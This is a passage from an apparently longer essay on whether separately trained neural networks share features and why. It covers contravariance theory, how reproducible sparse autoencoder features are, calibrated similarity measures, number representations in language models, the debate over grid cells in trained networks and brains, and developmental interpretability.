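Steps 1 to 3 make a sensible case for a common cause if the networks really share the feature. Step 4 needs its own evidence, because separately trained networks often have similar data, architectures and optimisers as well as similar tasks.

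### The claim of universality

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained several networks and tried to match their neurons, individually and in groups. They counted it as convergence when individual features were similar, or when groups of features spanned similar low-dimensional spaces even though the individual features differed.

In *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay about image classifiers, Chris Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, all of which they called speculative. One was universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. More recently, Simon and colleagues cited representations that recur across models as one piece of evidence that a theory of deep learning is possible.

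Universality is a claim about what networks share. It leaves open why they share it.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, proposed a reason why networks trained to recognise objects resemble the visual system. Their contravariance principle is that the harder a task is, the fewer networks can do it. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, far fewer networks can sort photographs into a thousand categories than can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background.

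Cao and Yamins call the principle a tautology, since adding constraints can only reduce the number of systems that satisfy them. But fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 10, and a harder task allows only the two at the ends. Two solutions picked at random are 3.3 apart on average for the easy task and 5 apart for the harder one. Whether real tasks behave like this is an empirical question, and Cao and Yamins present their approach as a heuristic. They also accept that a trait can be widespread by historical accident, when other solutions were possible but never arose.

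There is some direct evidence that harder tasks make networks more alike. In a 2025 study, Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, from different random starts. Networks trained on harder tasks had more similar dynamics, although their weights differed more.

Cao and Yamins add that smaller networks have fewer ways to solve a task, so the approach should work best when a network is just large enough to solve it. Making the network smaller than that can have the opposite effect. The narrow networks that Guo and colleagues studied didn't have room for every feature, and which of the identical ones survived was random.

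### When agreement has to reach individual neurons

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned part of this idea into theorems. In each network, layer ℓ computes

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell)$$

where φ is either ReLU or a smoothed version of it. Networks A and B are weakly aligned at a layer if one linear map *T* and one constant *a* convert A's values into B's for every input in the task, without losing information:

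$$z_\ell^B = T z_\ell^A + a$$

Two networks are strongly aligned if their neurons match one to one, apart from their order and scale. Weak alignment also allows the networks to mix the same information differently across their neurons.

Yamins and Nayebi proved that if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, the neurons that the task uses in the earlier layer must match. Suppose two neurons in network A receive the values *u* and *v*, and two in network B receive *u* + *v* and *u* − *v*. Adding and subtracting turns either pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned at this layer. After the ReLU, A's first neuron outputs max(0, *u*), which bends where *u* = 0. B's outputs bend where *u* = −*v* and where *u* = *v*. No weighted sum of B's outputs can reproduce a bend at *u* = 0, so if A's next layer uses that neuron, the networks won't be weakly aligned at that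 next layer. They can be aligned there only if B also has a neuron that receives *u*, possibly rescaled.

A ReLU neuron counts as used if its input is above zero for some examples and below zero for others, and if the next layer gives its output some weight. The measure of task difficulty is the smallest number of used neurons with which a network of the given architecture can bring its loss down to ε:

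$$m_\ell(\varepsilon) = \min\{k : \text{some network using } k \text{ neurons in layer } \ell \text{ has loss} \le \varepsilon\}$$

If *d*_ℓ is the number of neurons in A's layer, the fraction of them with an exact match in B is at least

$$\text{AxisAlign}_\ell(A,B) \ge \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell}$$

For example, if a layer has 500 neurons and the task can't be done with fewer than 400, at least 80% of A's neurons have a counterpart in B. If 50 would be enough, the theorem guarantees only 10%.

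This result assumes weak alignment at two layers, but a further theorem needs agreement only at the last layer. Each network computes its last layer's values by adding up the outputs of neurons in the previous layer. If none of those neurons is redundant, only one set of inputs to them could have produced those values, for almost all settings of the weights. The previous layer must therefore match too, and the same reasoning applies to the layer before that. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering.

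Real networks agree only approximately. For that case, they prove a limit on the fraction of neurons in layer *r* that lack a close match in the other network. It is at most

$$\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{e_s \, L_r L_{r+1} \cdots L_{s-1}}{1-\theta}\right)^2$$

Here *e*ₛ is the mismatch at the last layer *s*, and θ is how closely two neurons have to match, with 1 for a perfect match. *L*_ℓ limits how much the mismatch can grow in one step back. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate *L*_ℓ for real networks, but the result depends heavily on it. With 1,000 neurons per layer, an *e*ₛ of 0.1, a θ of 0.9 and every *L*_ℓ equal to 2, at least 99.6% of the neurons match one layer back. Five layers back, the limit on unmatched neurons is above 100%, so the result no longer guarantees that any neurons match.

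### What the theorems exclude

Zippering requires minimal networks (those without redundant neurons), but engineers often train networks larger than the task requires. Yamins and Nayebi reply that a model can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the neurons in each layer. They point out that language models' loss keeps falling as the models grow, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't replace measuring *m*_ℓ/*d*_ℓ, which they say would require experiments such as pruning neurons or retraining with narrower layers.

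The measure of difficulty also depends on the architecture. Yamins and Nayebi extend zippering to networks of different depths and widths, as long as their steps correspond, but this doesn't cover every way of doing a task. For example, the transformer that relied mainly on five frequencies did modular addition without most of the features that simpler networks learn for it.

The starting assumption is also demanding, because two image classifiers can label every picture correctly and still give the categories different scores, in which case their last layers need not agree. The proof also allows exceptions. These would have probability zero if weights were chosen evenly from all possible settings, but training doesn't choose weights that way. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training would favour the exceptions, but they leave the question open.

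For language models, the theorems' most important limit is that only weak alignment applies to the residual stream, the main stream of activations that each block of a transformer reads from and adds to. Strong alignment applies to the neurons and attention heads inside the blocks, but researchers look for many features in the residual stream, including the month circle. The theorems can therefore support the claim that two language models carry the same information in that stream, but not that they divide it into the same features.

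### Two dictionaries for the same network

To check whether networks share features, researchers first have to find the features, often with sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested how repeatable this method is by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its counterpart had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder.

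Autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 features, shared only 30% of their features. Those trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000 features, shared 42%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

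An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that training was robust to the choice between two random seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and a different method of enforcing sparsity. In their own tests, agreement between seeds was lower for larger dictionaries and higher for autoencoders with the older ReLU design.

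Both autoencoders in a pair describe the same network, so their disagreement can't come from a difference between networks. If two autoencoders for one network share only 30% of their features, a similarly low overlap between autoencoders for two different networks would be weak evidence that the networks differ.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked at which features fail to reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the decoders and used dictionaries an eighth the size of those for Llama.

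Removing unstable features also did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. They chose that ratio because the unstable features were active less than half as often. Automatic explanations of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

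Individual unstable features seldom reappeared, but as a group they occupied similar subspaces in every run. For example, one autoencoder might cover the month circle's plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest directions from the two sets are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, so none counts as a match even though both autoencoders found the same plane. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues created 80 features with generic directions and another 20 confined to a plane. The generic ones reappeared nearly every time, and those in the plane about a quarter of the time. The team doesn't claim that all unstable features in real models arise like this.

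Only 0.3% of the ReLU design's features were unstable, but the design reproduced 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for the main design. Stability alone therefore doesn't identify the best dictionary. As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable features disappeared, but automatic explanations could still score highly. This makes features that reappear across dictionaries better candidates for something the network learned than features that only have a convincing description.

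### Similarity depends on the measure

Other researchers compare whole sets of activations without first dividing them into features. The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some models learn from images and others from text. Contravariance, by contrast, concerns networks that do the same task.

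A common measure of similarity is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let *X* and *Y* hold two models' activations for the same inputs, with one row per input and each column averaging zero. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|^2}{\|X^\top X\|\,\|Y^\top Y\|}$$

The score is 1 if one set of activations is a rotated or uniformly rescaled version of the other, but unrelated activations can also score well above 0. If both sets are random, with *n* inputs and *d* dimensions, the expected score is roughly *d*/(*d* + *n*), which is 0.89 when there are eight times as many dimensions as inputs.

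*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that this distorts comparisons between small and large models, because large models have more dimensions. Large models also have more layers, and researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers, so large models have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected both problems by shuffling which inputs correspond. They recalculated the reported score for many shuffles and found the threshold τ that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed. If the largest possible score is 1, the calibrated score is

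$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.90 becomes 0.2.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. They also counted how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The correlation between this count and capability stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement between neighbours is about 1% here and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions.

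Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are increasingly alike in which items they place close together, but not in the distances between them. They say this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Unlike CKA, their neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these two differences by testing both relations and distances at local and global scales.

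Even a robust match between two models' neighbours is only indirect evidence that they share a feature. Both could place cats near dogs without having the same direction for cats.

Comparing neurons one by one can also cause the opposite error, hiding features that networks share. Suppose a neuron in one network responds only to feature 1, while its best counterpart in another responds equally to features 1, 2 and 3. If the features are uncorrelated, the neurons' correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58, even though both networks represent feature 1. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, tested this with pairs of toy networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 neurons. When the comparison was limited to features that both networks stored, almost no neuron in one network had a counterpart in the other with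 a correlation above 0.5.

Longon and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the dictionary features instead. Alignment rose sharply for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the two networks had stored too few of the same features. They also used 50,000 images to compare image classifiers trained from different random starts. Alignment rose at both layers they examined in a vision transformer. In ResNet50, an older design, it rose at a deep layer but fell at a middle one.

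Disagreement between autoencoders should make features harder to match, so the increases are good evidence that superposition had hidden some similarity. But when Longon and colleagues used linear regression, which can undo different mixtures by itself, replacing both networks' neurons with dictionary features usually lowered the score. They attribute this to reconstruction errors in the two autoencoders.

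### Shared task or shared circumstances?

Even if networks share a feature, the task may not be the reason. Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, describe a rival explanation for similarities between networks and brains, in which the statistics of the data, the structure of the task and the architecture are together enough to produce them. They propose holding the data and architecture fixed while varying how conditions change during training.

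Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from eight families to measure how much architecture contributes to their similarity. The average similarity score (CKA) was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones, and they conclude that much of the similarity is architectural. However, they used uncalibrated scores on at most 800 problems. With 800 problems, the expected score is 0.84 even for purely random activations with 4,096 dimensions, a common width for such models. The high score for untrained models may therefore come as much from the measure as from the architecture.

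Another of their results is harder to dismiss. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models failed, with an average CKA of 0.897, than on problems that most of them solved, where it was 0.830. The overlap between nearest neighbours was also higher on the failed problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. This is the opposite of what we would expect if similarity came from meeting the demands of a task. Only mathematics fit that expectation, with a CKA of 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that this is because arithmetic has few correct methods, which would fit contravariance, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

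They also found that different models can encode the same information without relying on it. A probe trained to predict from one model's activations whether that model's answer was correct had 66% accuracy on other models, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information that the probe used changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

The most useful experiments on the cause of a shared feature concern numbers. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined how language models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. They trained models with about 300 million weights, changing one factor at a time where they could. Their comparisons hold different things fixed from those of Longon and colleagues and of Gröger and colleagues:

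| Source | What they compared | Data | Architecture | Optimiser | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longon and colleagues | Image classifiers with different random starts | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Fu and colleagues | Transformers and recurrent networks | Same | Different | Same | Same |
| Fu and colleagues | Two optimisers, AdamW and Muon | Same | Same | Different | Same |
| Fu and colleagues | Original and altered text | Different | Same | Same | Same |
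| Fu and colleagues | Long and short sums | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| Gröger and colleagues | Vision and language models | Different | Different | Not controlled | Different |

Fu and colleagues first looked for patterns that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. They found them in every language model and word embedding they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number appears in the training text. A count isn't trained to do anything, so the patterns can't be there because they were useful for a task. In this case the patterns recur because they are in the data, and finding them in a network isn't evidence that the network needed them.

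They then tested whether a linear probe could find a number's last digit (its remainder after division by 10) from its embedding. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect accuracy. When trained on the same text with the AdamW optimiser, a transformer scored 72 and two newer kinds of recurrent network scored 70 and 80. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, stayed near 0, even though its repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's. The LSTM's average embeddings for different last digits were far apart, but individual numbers varied so much around those averages that the groups overlapped.

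Adding residual connections, which let information bypass a layer, enabled the LSTM to learn the usable feature. The optimiser made a smaller difference. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score from 72 to 85 but lowered one recurrent network's score from 80 to 77.

Altering the text shows what the usable feature depends on. Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to how common each number is. This kept the repeating pattern but removed any connection between a number and its context, and the transformer's score fell from 85 to chance. When they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score was 29. The score was 45 when each training sequence contained only one number and 77 when each contained up to eight.

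In next-word prediction, the data largely determines what the task demands, so these alterations changed both. They still support a functional explanation of the usable feature, because it disappeared once nothing in the context depended on the number. The repeating pattern remained after every alteration and is better explained as an imprint. But the demand alone wasn't enough to produce the usable feature, because the original LSTM faced the same demand as the transformer and didn't develop it.

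Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition, which let them change the demand more directly. The models' vocabulary has a single token for each number up to 999, so longer numbers take several tokens. To add 1,700 and 2,600, a model has to add 700 and 600, write 300 and carry 1, which requires addition modulo 1,000. With numbers of up to nine digits, training with either optimiser produced nearly perfect scores for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10.

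When sums were no greater than 999, nothing wrapped around, and the scores stayed near chance. The patterns in the embeddings varied with the optimiser and the random start. One of the two AdamW runs still learned to solve new sums, so short addition doesn't require these features. This comparison is much stronger evidence about need than a survey of existing models would be, because the features appeared only when the task included wrapping around.

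Fu and colleagues also varied the base in which they wrote the numbers, which tests whether the way digits wrap around determines the periods. With six-digit sums in base 10, the probes perfectly recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, they did so for 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the patterns had arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance, although digit wrap-around should have produced periods such as 2, 4, 8 and 16. Fu and colleagues point out that 10 and 15, unlike 16, are products of two numbers with no common factor, which lets a network split the problem into smaller independent ones. If they are right, base 12 should behave like bases 10 and 15, with periods of 3 and 4.

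## A disputed case: grid cells in trained networks and in brains

In 2005, researchers reported neurons in rats that fire when the animal is at any of many evenly spaced places in a room. Most neuroscientists now think that these neurons, called grid cells, help an animal keep track of where it is. It is harder to establish whether this task also explains the even spacing, and attempts to show that it does using trained networks led to a long dispute.

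### A map that repeats

A grid cell fires whenever an animal reaches a corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles covering the floor. Researchers call the lattice hexagonal because each corner has six nearest neighbours. Grid cells are in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire at only one or a few places.

Path integration means working out one's position from one's own movements. If *x* is the position and *v* the velocity, each small step in time Δ*t* changes the position to

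$$x(t+\Delta t) = x(t) + v(t)\,\Delta t$$

A brain has to do this sum by changing which neurons are active. Suppose a corridor has 12 positions, and number both positions and cells from 0. A place code could use 12 cells, one per position. A repeating code could use a group of 3 cells whose activity repeats every 3 positions and a group of 4 whose activity repeats every 4. Position 7 activates cell 1 in the smaller group and cell 3 in the larger one, and no other position activates that pair. When the animal moves two positions forward, the activity in each group moves two cells along and wraps around, to cells 0 and 1, which is the code for position 9. The repeating code needs only 7 cells, and the rule for updating it is the same everywhere in the corridor.

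Cells that fired at irregularly scattered places could also save neurons, but the brain would then have to learn separately, for each position, which cells should fire next. *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of the theories, argues that grid cells combine an economical code with easy updating. It also cites an experiment in which a genetic change disrupted grid cells in mice but left other spatially selective cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. This is good evidence for a role function, but it doesn't show why the lattice is hexagonal or whether another code would have worked as well.

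### From trained networks to brains

In *Using artificial neural networks to ask 'why' questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs (2023) defend a general method for explaining why brains have particular properties. Researchers optimise networks for a task that people perform and check when the networks resemble human behaviour and brains. If optimising for the task produces a property that the brain also has, the task may explain why the brain has it. Kanwisher and colleagues point to successes in vision and hearing.

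The argument works only if nobody built the property into the network. Kanwisher told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the similarity between image-recognition networks and brains "did not have to be". If networks trained for other tasks also have the property, the particular task explains little.

Grid cells seemed an ideal case. In 2018, Cueva and Wei trained recurrent networks to compute position from velocity and found units with grid-like patterns of activity. Banino and colleagues reported hexagonal patterns in a larger network trained to predict the activity of simulated place cells. Edvard Moser, a co-discoverer of grid cells, called that paper "very exciting", as Kwon reported in *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain*.

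The networks' grids resembled the brain's hexagonal grids less than they first seemed to. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, point out that Cueva and Wei's grids were square. They also found that Banino and colleagues' units scored no higher for hexagonal symmetry than smoothed random noise. Smoothed noise has bumps of roughly similar size and spacing, so a few noise patterns look like grids by chance.

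### Where the hexagons come from

Sorscher and colleagues got much more regular hexagons by changing two things. They prevented the units' activity from going below zero, and they gave the simulated place cells an inhibitory surround, so that each was active at its centre and suppressed in a ring around it. In the simplest version of their theory, a unit's activity *g* across all the places in a room minimises

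$$\|P - gg^\top P\|^2 + \text{penalty}(g), \qquad g^\top g = 1$$

Each column of *P* is one place cell's target activity across the room. The penalty is large when *g* is negative. The first term is smallest when *g* is the strongest pattern in the matrix *PP*ᵀ, whose entries measure how similar the targets are at each pair of places.

As with the month circle, the patterns are waves if similarity depends only on displacement, and the slowest waves are strongest if it simply fades with distance. The inhibitory surround changes this. In one dimension, subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one gives a target of the form

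$$\alpha_E\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma_I^2}$$

where *d* is the distance from the centre. Up to a constant, the strength of a wave of frequency *k* in this target is

$$\alpha_E\sigma_E\, e^{-\sigma_E^2k^2/2} - \alpha_I\sigma_I\, e^{-\sigma_I^2k^2/2}$$

With heights of 2 and 1 and widths of 1 and 2, the strength is 0 at *k* = 0, 0.94 at *k* = 1 and 0.02 at *k* = 3. The target therefore favours waves of medium length. Doubling both widths doubles the favoured wavelength and the grid spacing.

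On a floor, waves of the favoured length can run in any direction, and the penalty on negative activity favours some combinations of them over others. Two waves of amplitude 1 at right angles add up to a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. Three such waves at 120° to one another add up to a hexagonal pattern that rises to 3 but falls only to −1.5, so it is penalised less.

Sorscher and colleagues tested this in three kinds of network. All three learned square grids when the targets were broad, and irregular patterns when the targets had a surround. When the researchers kept the surround and also ruled out negative activity, the networks learned hexagons. One of the three received no information about movement and did no path integration. The theory's equation doesn't include movement either, so the theory explains the hexagons by the targets and the constraint against negative activity.

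### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete questioned whether path integration had produced the grids. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, optimiser, targets and other settings. They counted a network as a path integrator if its average error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one unit scored above 0.8 for hexagonal symmetry. Most networks learned to path-integrate, but few met even this lenient test for grid cells.

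The proportion itself doesn't mean much, because it depends on which settings the researchers chose. They concentrated on settings close to those that had worked before, which should have favoured grid cells. The more important finding is that the required output made the difference. Networks that had to output coordinates, or the activity of place cells without a surround, learned the task without developing grid cells.

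Even targets with a surround seldom produced grids. The earlier papers described the target as a difference of two bell curves of equal height, but their code used a variant called a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues used the target as described, no grids formed. They then tried other heights in the range where the theory allows grids, and only one of 1,086 runs did better than the networks trained on the variant. Two more runs with that run's settings but different random starts did poorly.

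The width of the targets determined the spacing of the grid, and nearly all the networks had only one spacing, whereas a rat's grid cells have several. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the simulated place cells several fields of different sizes, as real ones often have, the networks still tracked position accurately but the grids disappeared.

Sorscher and colleagues published a reply in November 2022. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the reply argued that the existing theory already accounted for these results, that grids tolerate changes in the width of the targets, and that targets without a surround can also produce grids. The critics answered that the reply had tested only widths from 11 to 13 cm, while they had tested 8 to 20 cm. The new code for targets without a surround produced square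 grids, and only with a high learning rate, certain optimisers and half the units randomly switched off during training, none of which was necessary for good path integration.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Sorscher and colleagues, like their critics, call the surround essential and accept that a network can have grid cells without path-integrating. The two sides disagree about whether the results still show that path integration explains hexagonal grids. I think the critics are right that the results don't show this, because the hexagons depend on a property of the targets that path integration doesn't require.

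Real place cells also don't seem to have that property. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, conclude that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Dorrell and Whittington also regard the unrealistic targets as the more serious problem. They are less worried about sensitivity to settings, since the brain could use the settings that work. It could, but an explanation would then have to include why the brain has those settings.

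### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington want a theory to explain three properties of grid cells besides their hexagonal firing pattern. Grid cells come in modules, groups of cells whose lattices have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. Each animal has several modules with different lattices. Ordinary grid cells also coexist with conjunctive cells, which fire at lattice points only when the animal faces a particular direction.

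They first consider a brain that needs only an efficient code for position. When neurons are plentiful and can't have negative activity, the best code generally consists of place cells. A grid cell responds identically at every point of its lattice, and the other cells in its module can't distinguish those points either, because their lattices repeat in the same way. Rotating some of the lattices, or breaking them up, would usually encode position better.

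Path integration gives the cells a reason to share a lattice. Write *g*(*x*) for the activity of all the cells at position *x*. One way to express the requirement is

$$g(x+\Delta x) = W(\Delta x)\,g(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

The matrix *W* depends on the step Δ*x* but not on the starting point, so the same step must always change the code in the same way. Models that favour waves of a certain length but don't path-integrate produce hexagons in two orientations, 30° apart. Adding path integration to these models makes the lattices line up. So path integration explains the alignment, which efficient coding alone can't, but it doesn't explain the hexagons by itself.

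Getting several modules requires a different reward for telling places apart. Many models keep rewarding the network for separating two places even when their codes are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington's preferred objective instead penalises each pair of distant places by

$$e^{-\|g(x)-g(x')\|^2/2s^2}$$

where *s* sets how different two codes need to be. Moving two codes from a distance of *s* to 2*s* cuts this penalty from 0.61 to 0.14, whereas moving them from 3*s* to 4*s* saves only about 0.01. The network therefore gains most by separating the places that it still confuses. Combining modules does this well, just as the groups of 3 and 4 cells distinguished 12 positions.

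Dorrell and Whittington calculated the best codes for a small number of neurons with non-negative activity and a fixed total strength:

| Requirement | Reward continues for well-separated places | Reward levels off |
|---|---|---|
| Encode position | Place cells | Cells with several scattered fields |
| Encode position and path-integrate | One grid module | Several grid modules |

If there are more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells are best in all four cases. So a shortage of neurons is part of the explanation, as a shortage of dimensions was for superposition. Path integration, a reward that levels off and these biological limits together produce hexagonal grids, aligned modules and more than one module.

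Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that derive several aligned modules as the best solution. They helped create one, and Schaeffer's group created the other. It is encouraging that critics of the original claim arrived at a similar account, but both models use the same kind of reward, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

### Conjunctive cells and the third dimension

No model of this kind yet produces conjunctive cells. In older, hand-designed models, these cells update the estimate of position as the animal moves. A conjunctive cell tuned to northward movement receives input from an ordinary grid cell and passes activity to another grid cell whose lattice lies slightly further north. Estimates of the connections between the two cell types in real brains match this arrangement. The models that produce several modules instead update position with a matrix that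 changes with each movement, so they work without conjunctive cells.

Standard recurrent networks could in principle develop them, but appear to use a different method. Dorrell and Whittington cite studies in which units with striped patterns did the path integration, and the networks did not need their grid cells. Sorscher and colleagues, by contrast, found that ablating the most grid-like units clearly impaired path integration, while ablating the least grid-like ones had little effect. These results are hard to reconcile, so the role of grid units in these networks remains uncertain.

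Three-dimensional space is another problem for most of the theories. They predict that a grid cell's firing fields will form a regular, densely packed lattice, but the fields recorded in animals moving through a volume have at most local order.

### Grid and place cells from predicting the next observation

In the earlier networks, researchers either specified the position that a network had to report or supplied the place cells. Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, did neither. Their network receives noisy, partly hidden sensory observations, along with its speed and how far it has turned, and has to predict the next complete observation. Each of its 2,048 units either excites all the units it connects to or inhibits them all, following Dale's law, which generally holds for neurons in the brain.

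The main network developed 58 grid-like units and 307 place-like units. The place-like units appeared earlier in training, as place cells do in young rats. In three dimensions, the grid-like fields had only local order, similar to those in flying bats. Wang and colleagues suggest that place cells help correct the incomplete observations, while grid cells help predict how movement will change them.

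Their tests support part of this. When they hid most of each observation, grid-like patterns did not form. Without Dale's law, the number of grid-like units fell from 58 to 3, and when the units could learn a constant offset to their activity, there were none. Grid-like units still formed when the researchers removed the movement signal, presumably because successive observations reveal how the animal is moving. The relevant training pressure may therefore be the need to predict how a situation changes, whether or not the network receives a movement signal.

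Across ten random starts, the network had an average of 30 grid-like units, with a standard deviation of 19, so a drop to 3 in a single comparison is suggestive but not conclusive. Wang and colleagues counted units with a symmetry score above 0.3, or above 0.1 when they tested 1,000 combinations of settings, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues had required 0.8. The model also produces only one module, so it replaces the artificial targets but doesn't explain everything that the more abstract theories explain.

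### Finding evidence that separates the explanations

A property supports one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. This can be written as a ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{property} \mid \text{explanation})}{P(\text{property} \mid \text{rival})}$$

Hexagons are only weak evidence for path integration over a code for position with the right targets, since models of both kinds produce them. Aligned lattices are much stronger evidence for path integration. Researchers could see this difference only because they trained or analysed networks under rival objectives and compared more than one property.

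A good overall match to the brain can be equally uninformative. An earlier study, whose authors included Nayebi and Yamins (later of contravariance theory), found that path-integrating networks could predict recordings from mice almost as well as recordings from other mice could. Schaeffer and colleagues noticed that the networks that predicted best were those whose activity varied in more dimensions. They measured this with the participation ratio,

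$$\frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}$$

where λᵣ is the amount of variation along direction *r*. The ratio is 4 if the variation is spread evenly over four directions and 1 if it all lies along one. More dimensions give a regression more patterns to combine, whatever the network's task. Sorscher and colleagues found something similar when random patterns with the same average and correlations as real neurons predicted recordings about as well as another animal's neurons did.

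Deciding on the properties in advance guards against adjusting settings until the expected pattern appears. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt that trained networks would have predicted grid cells if nobody had known about them. Older theories made better predictions. Before 2005, a hand-designed model of path integration predicted cells with repeating fields, although on a square lattice. Later models of the same family correctly predicted that the relationships between grid cells would stay the same across environments and during sleep.

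The month circle meets this standard fairly well, because the theory predicts the relative sizes of several waves as well as the order of the months. Testing the addition circles of Llama-3.1-8B in another number base would also meet it if researchers wrote down beforehand which periods should appear and which sums should fail when they ablate each circle. They could then vary the architecture, optimiser and number format one at a time, train each version from several random starts, and report any networks that learned to add without the circles.

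## Developmental explanation: how a feature forms during training

In the dispute over grid cells, researchers mostly compared networks that had finished training. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks this habit misleads people throughout interpretability. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she argued that someone who ignores a system's development will struggle to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis". For example, Europeans once saw small birds feeding cuckoo chicks and admired their hospitality, but knowing how the cuckoo's behaviour evolved makes it clear that the small birds are being tricked.

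### What a finished network can't show

Saphra and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers many times with different random seeds, and the resulting models formed clusters that handled unfamiliar inputs differently. They suspected that training runs could get stuck in one region of possible weights. But the finished models would look the same if those in one cluster were just learning more slowly and would have joined the better cluster later. Checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training continued, which supported their suspicion, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

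Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. As Saphra explained in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), preventing these neurons from forming during training improves performance, so the classifier does not need them, even though their presence naturally suggests that it does. Discovering this required changing the training, because looking at checkpoints would not have been enough.

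Ablating a structure in a finished network can overstate or understate its importance, according to Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*. Removing the structure may cause damage because other parts of the model have adjusted to its presence, even though it no longer does anything useful. Or removing it may have little effect, even though the model needed it earlier in training to reach its final solution.

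A developmental explanation, unlike a functional one, covers the order in which structures formed, whether later ones depended on earlier ones, and what determined the timing. Researchers can see the order by comparing checkpoints saved during training. To establish dependence, they have to prevent the earlier structure from forming and see whether the later one still appears.

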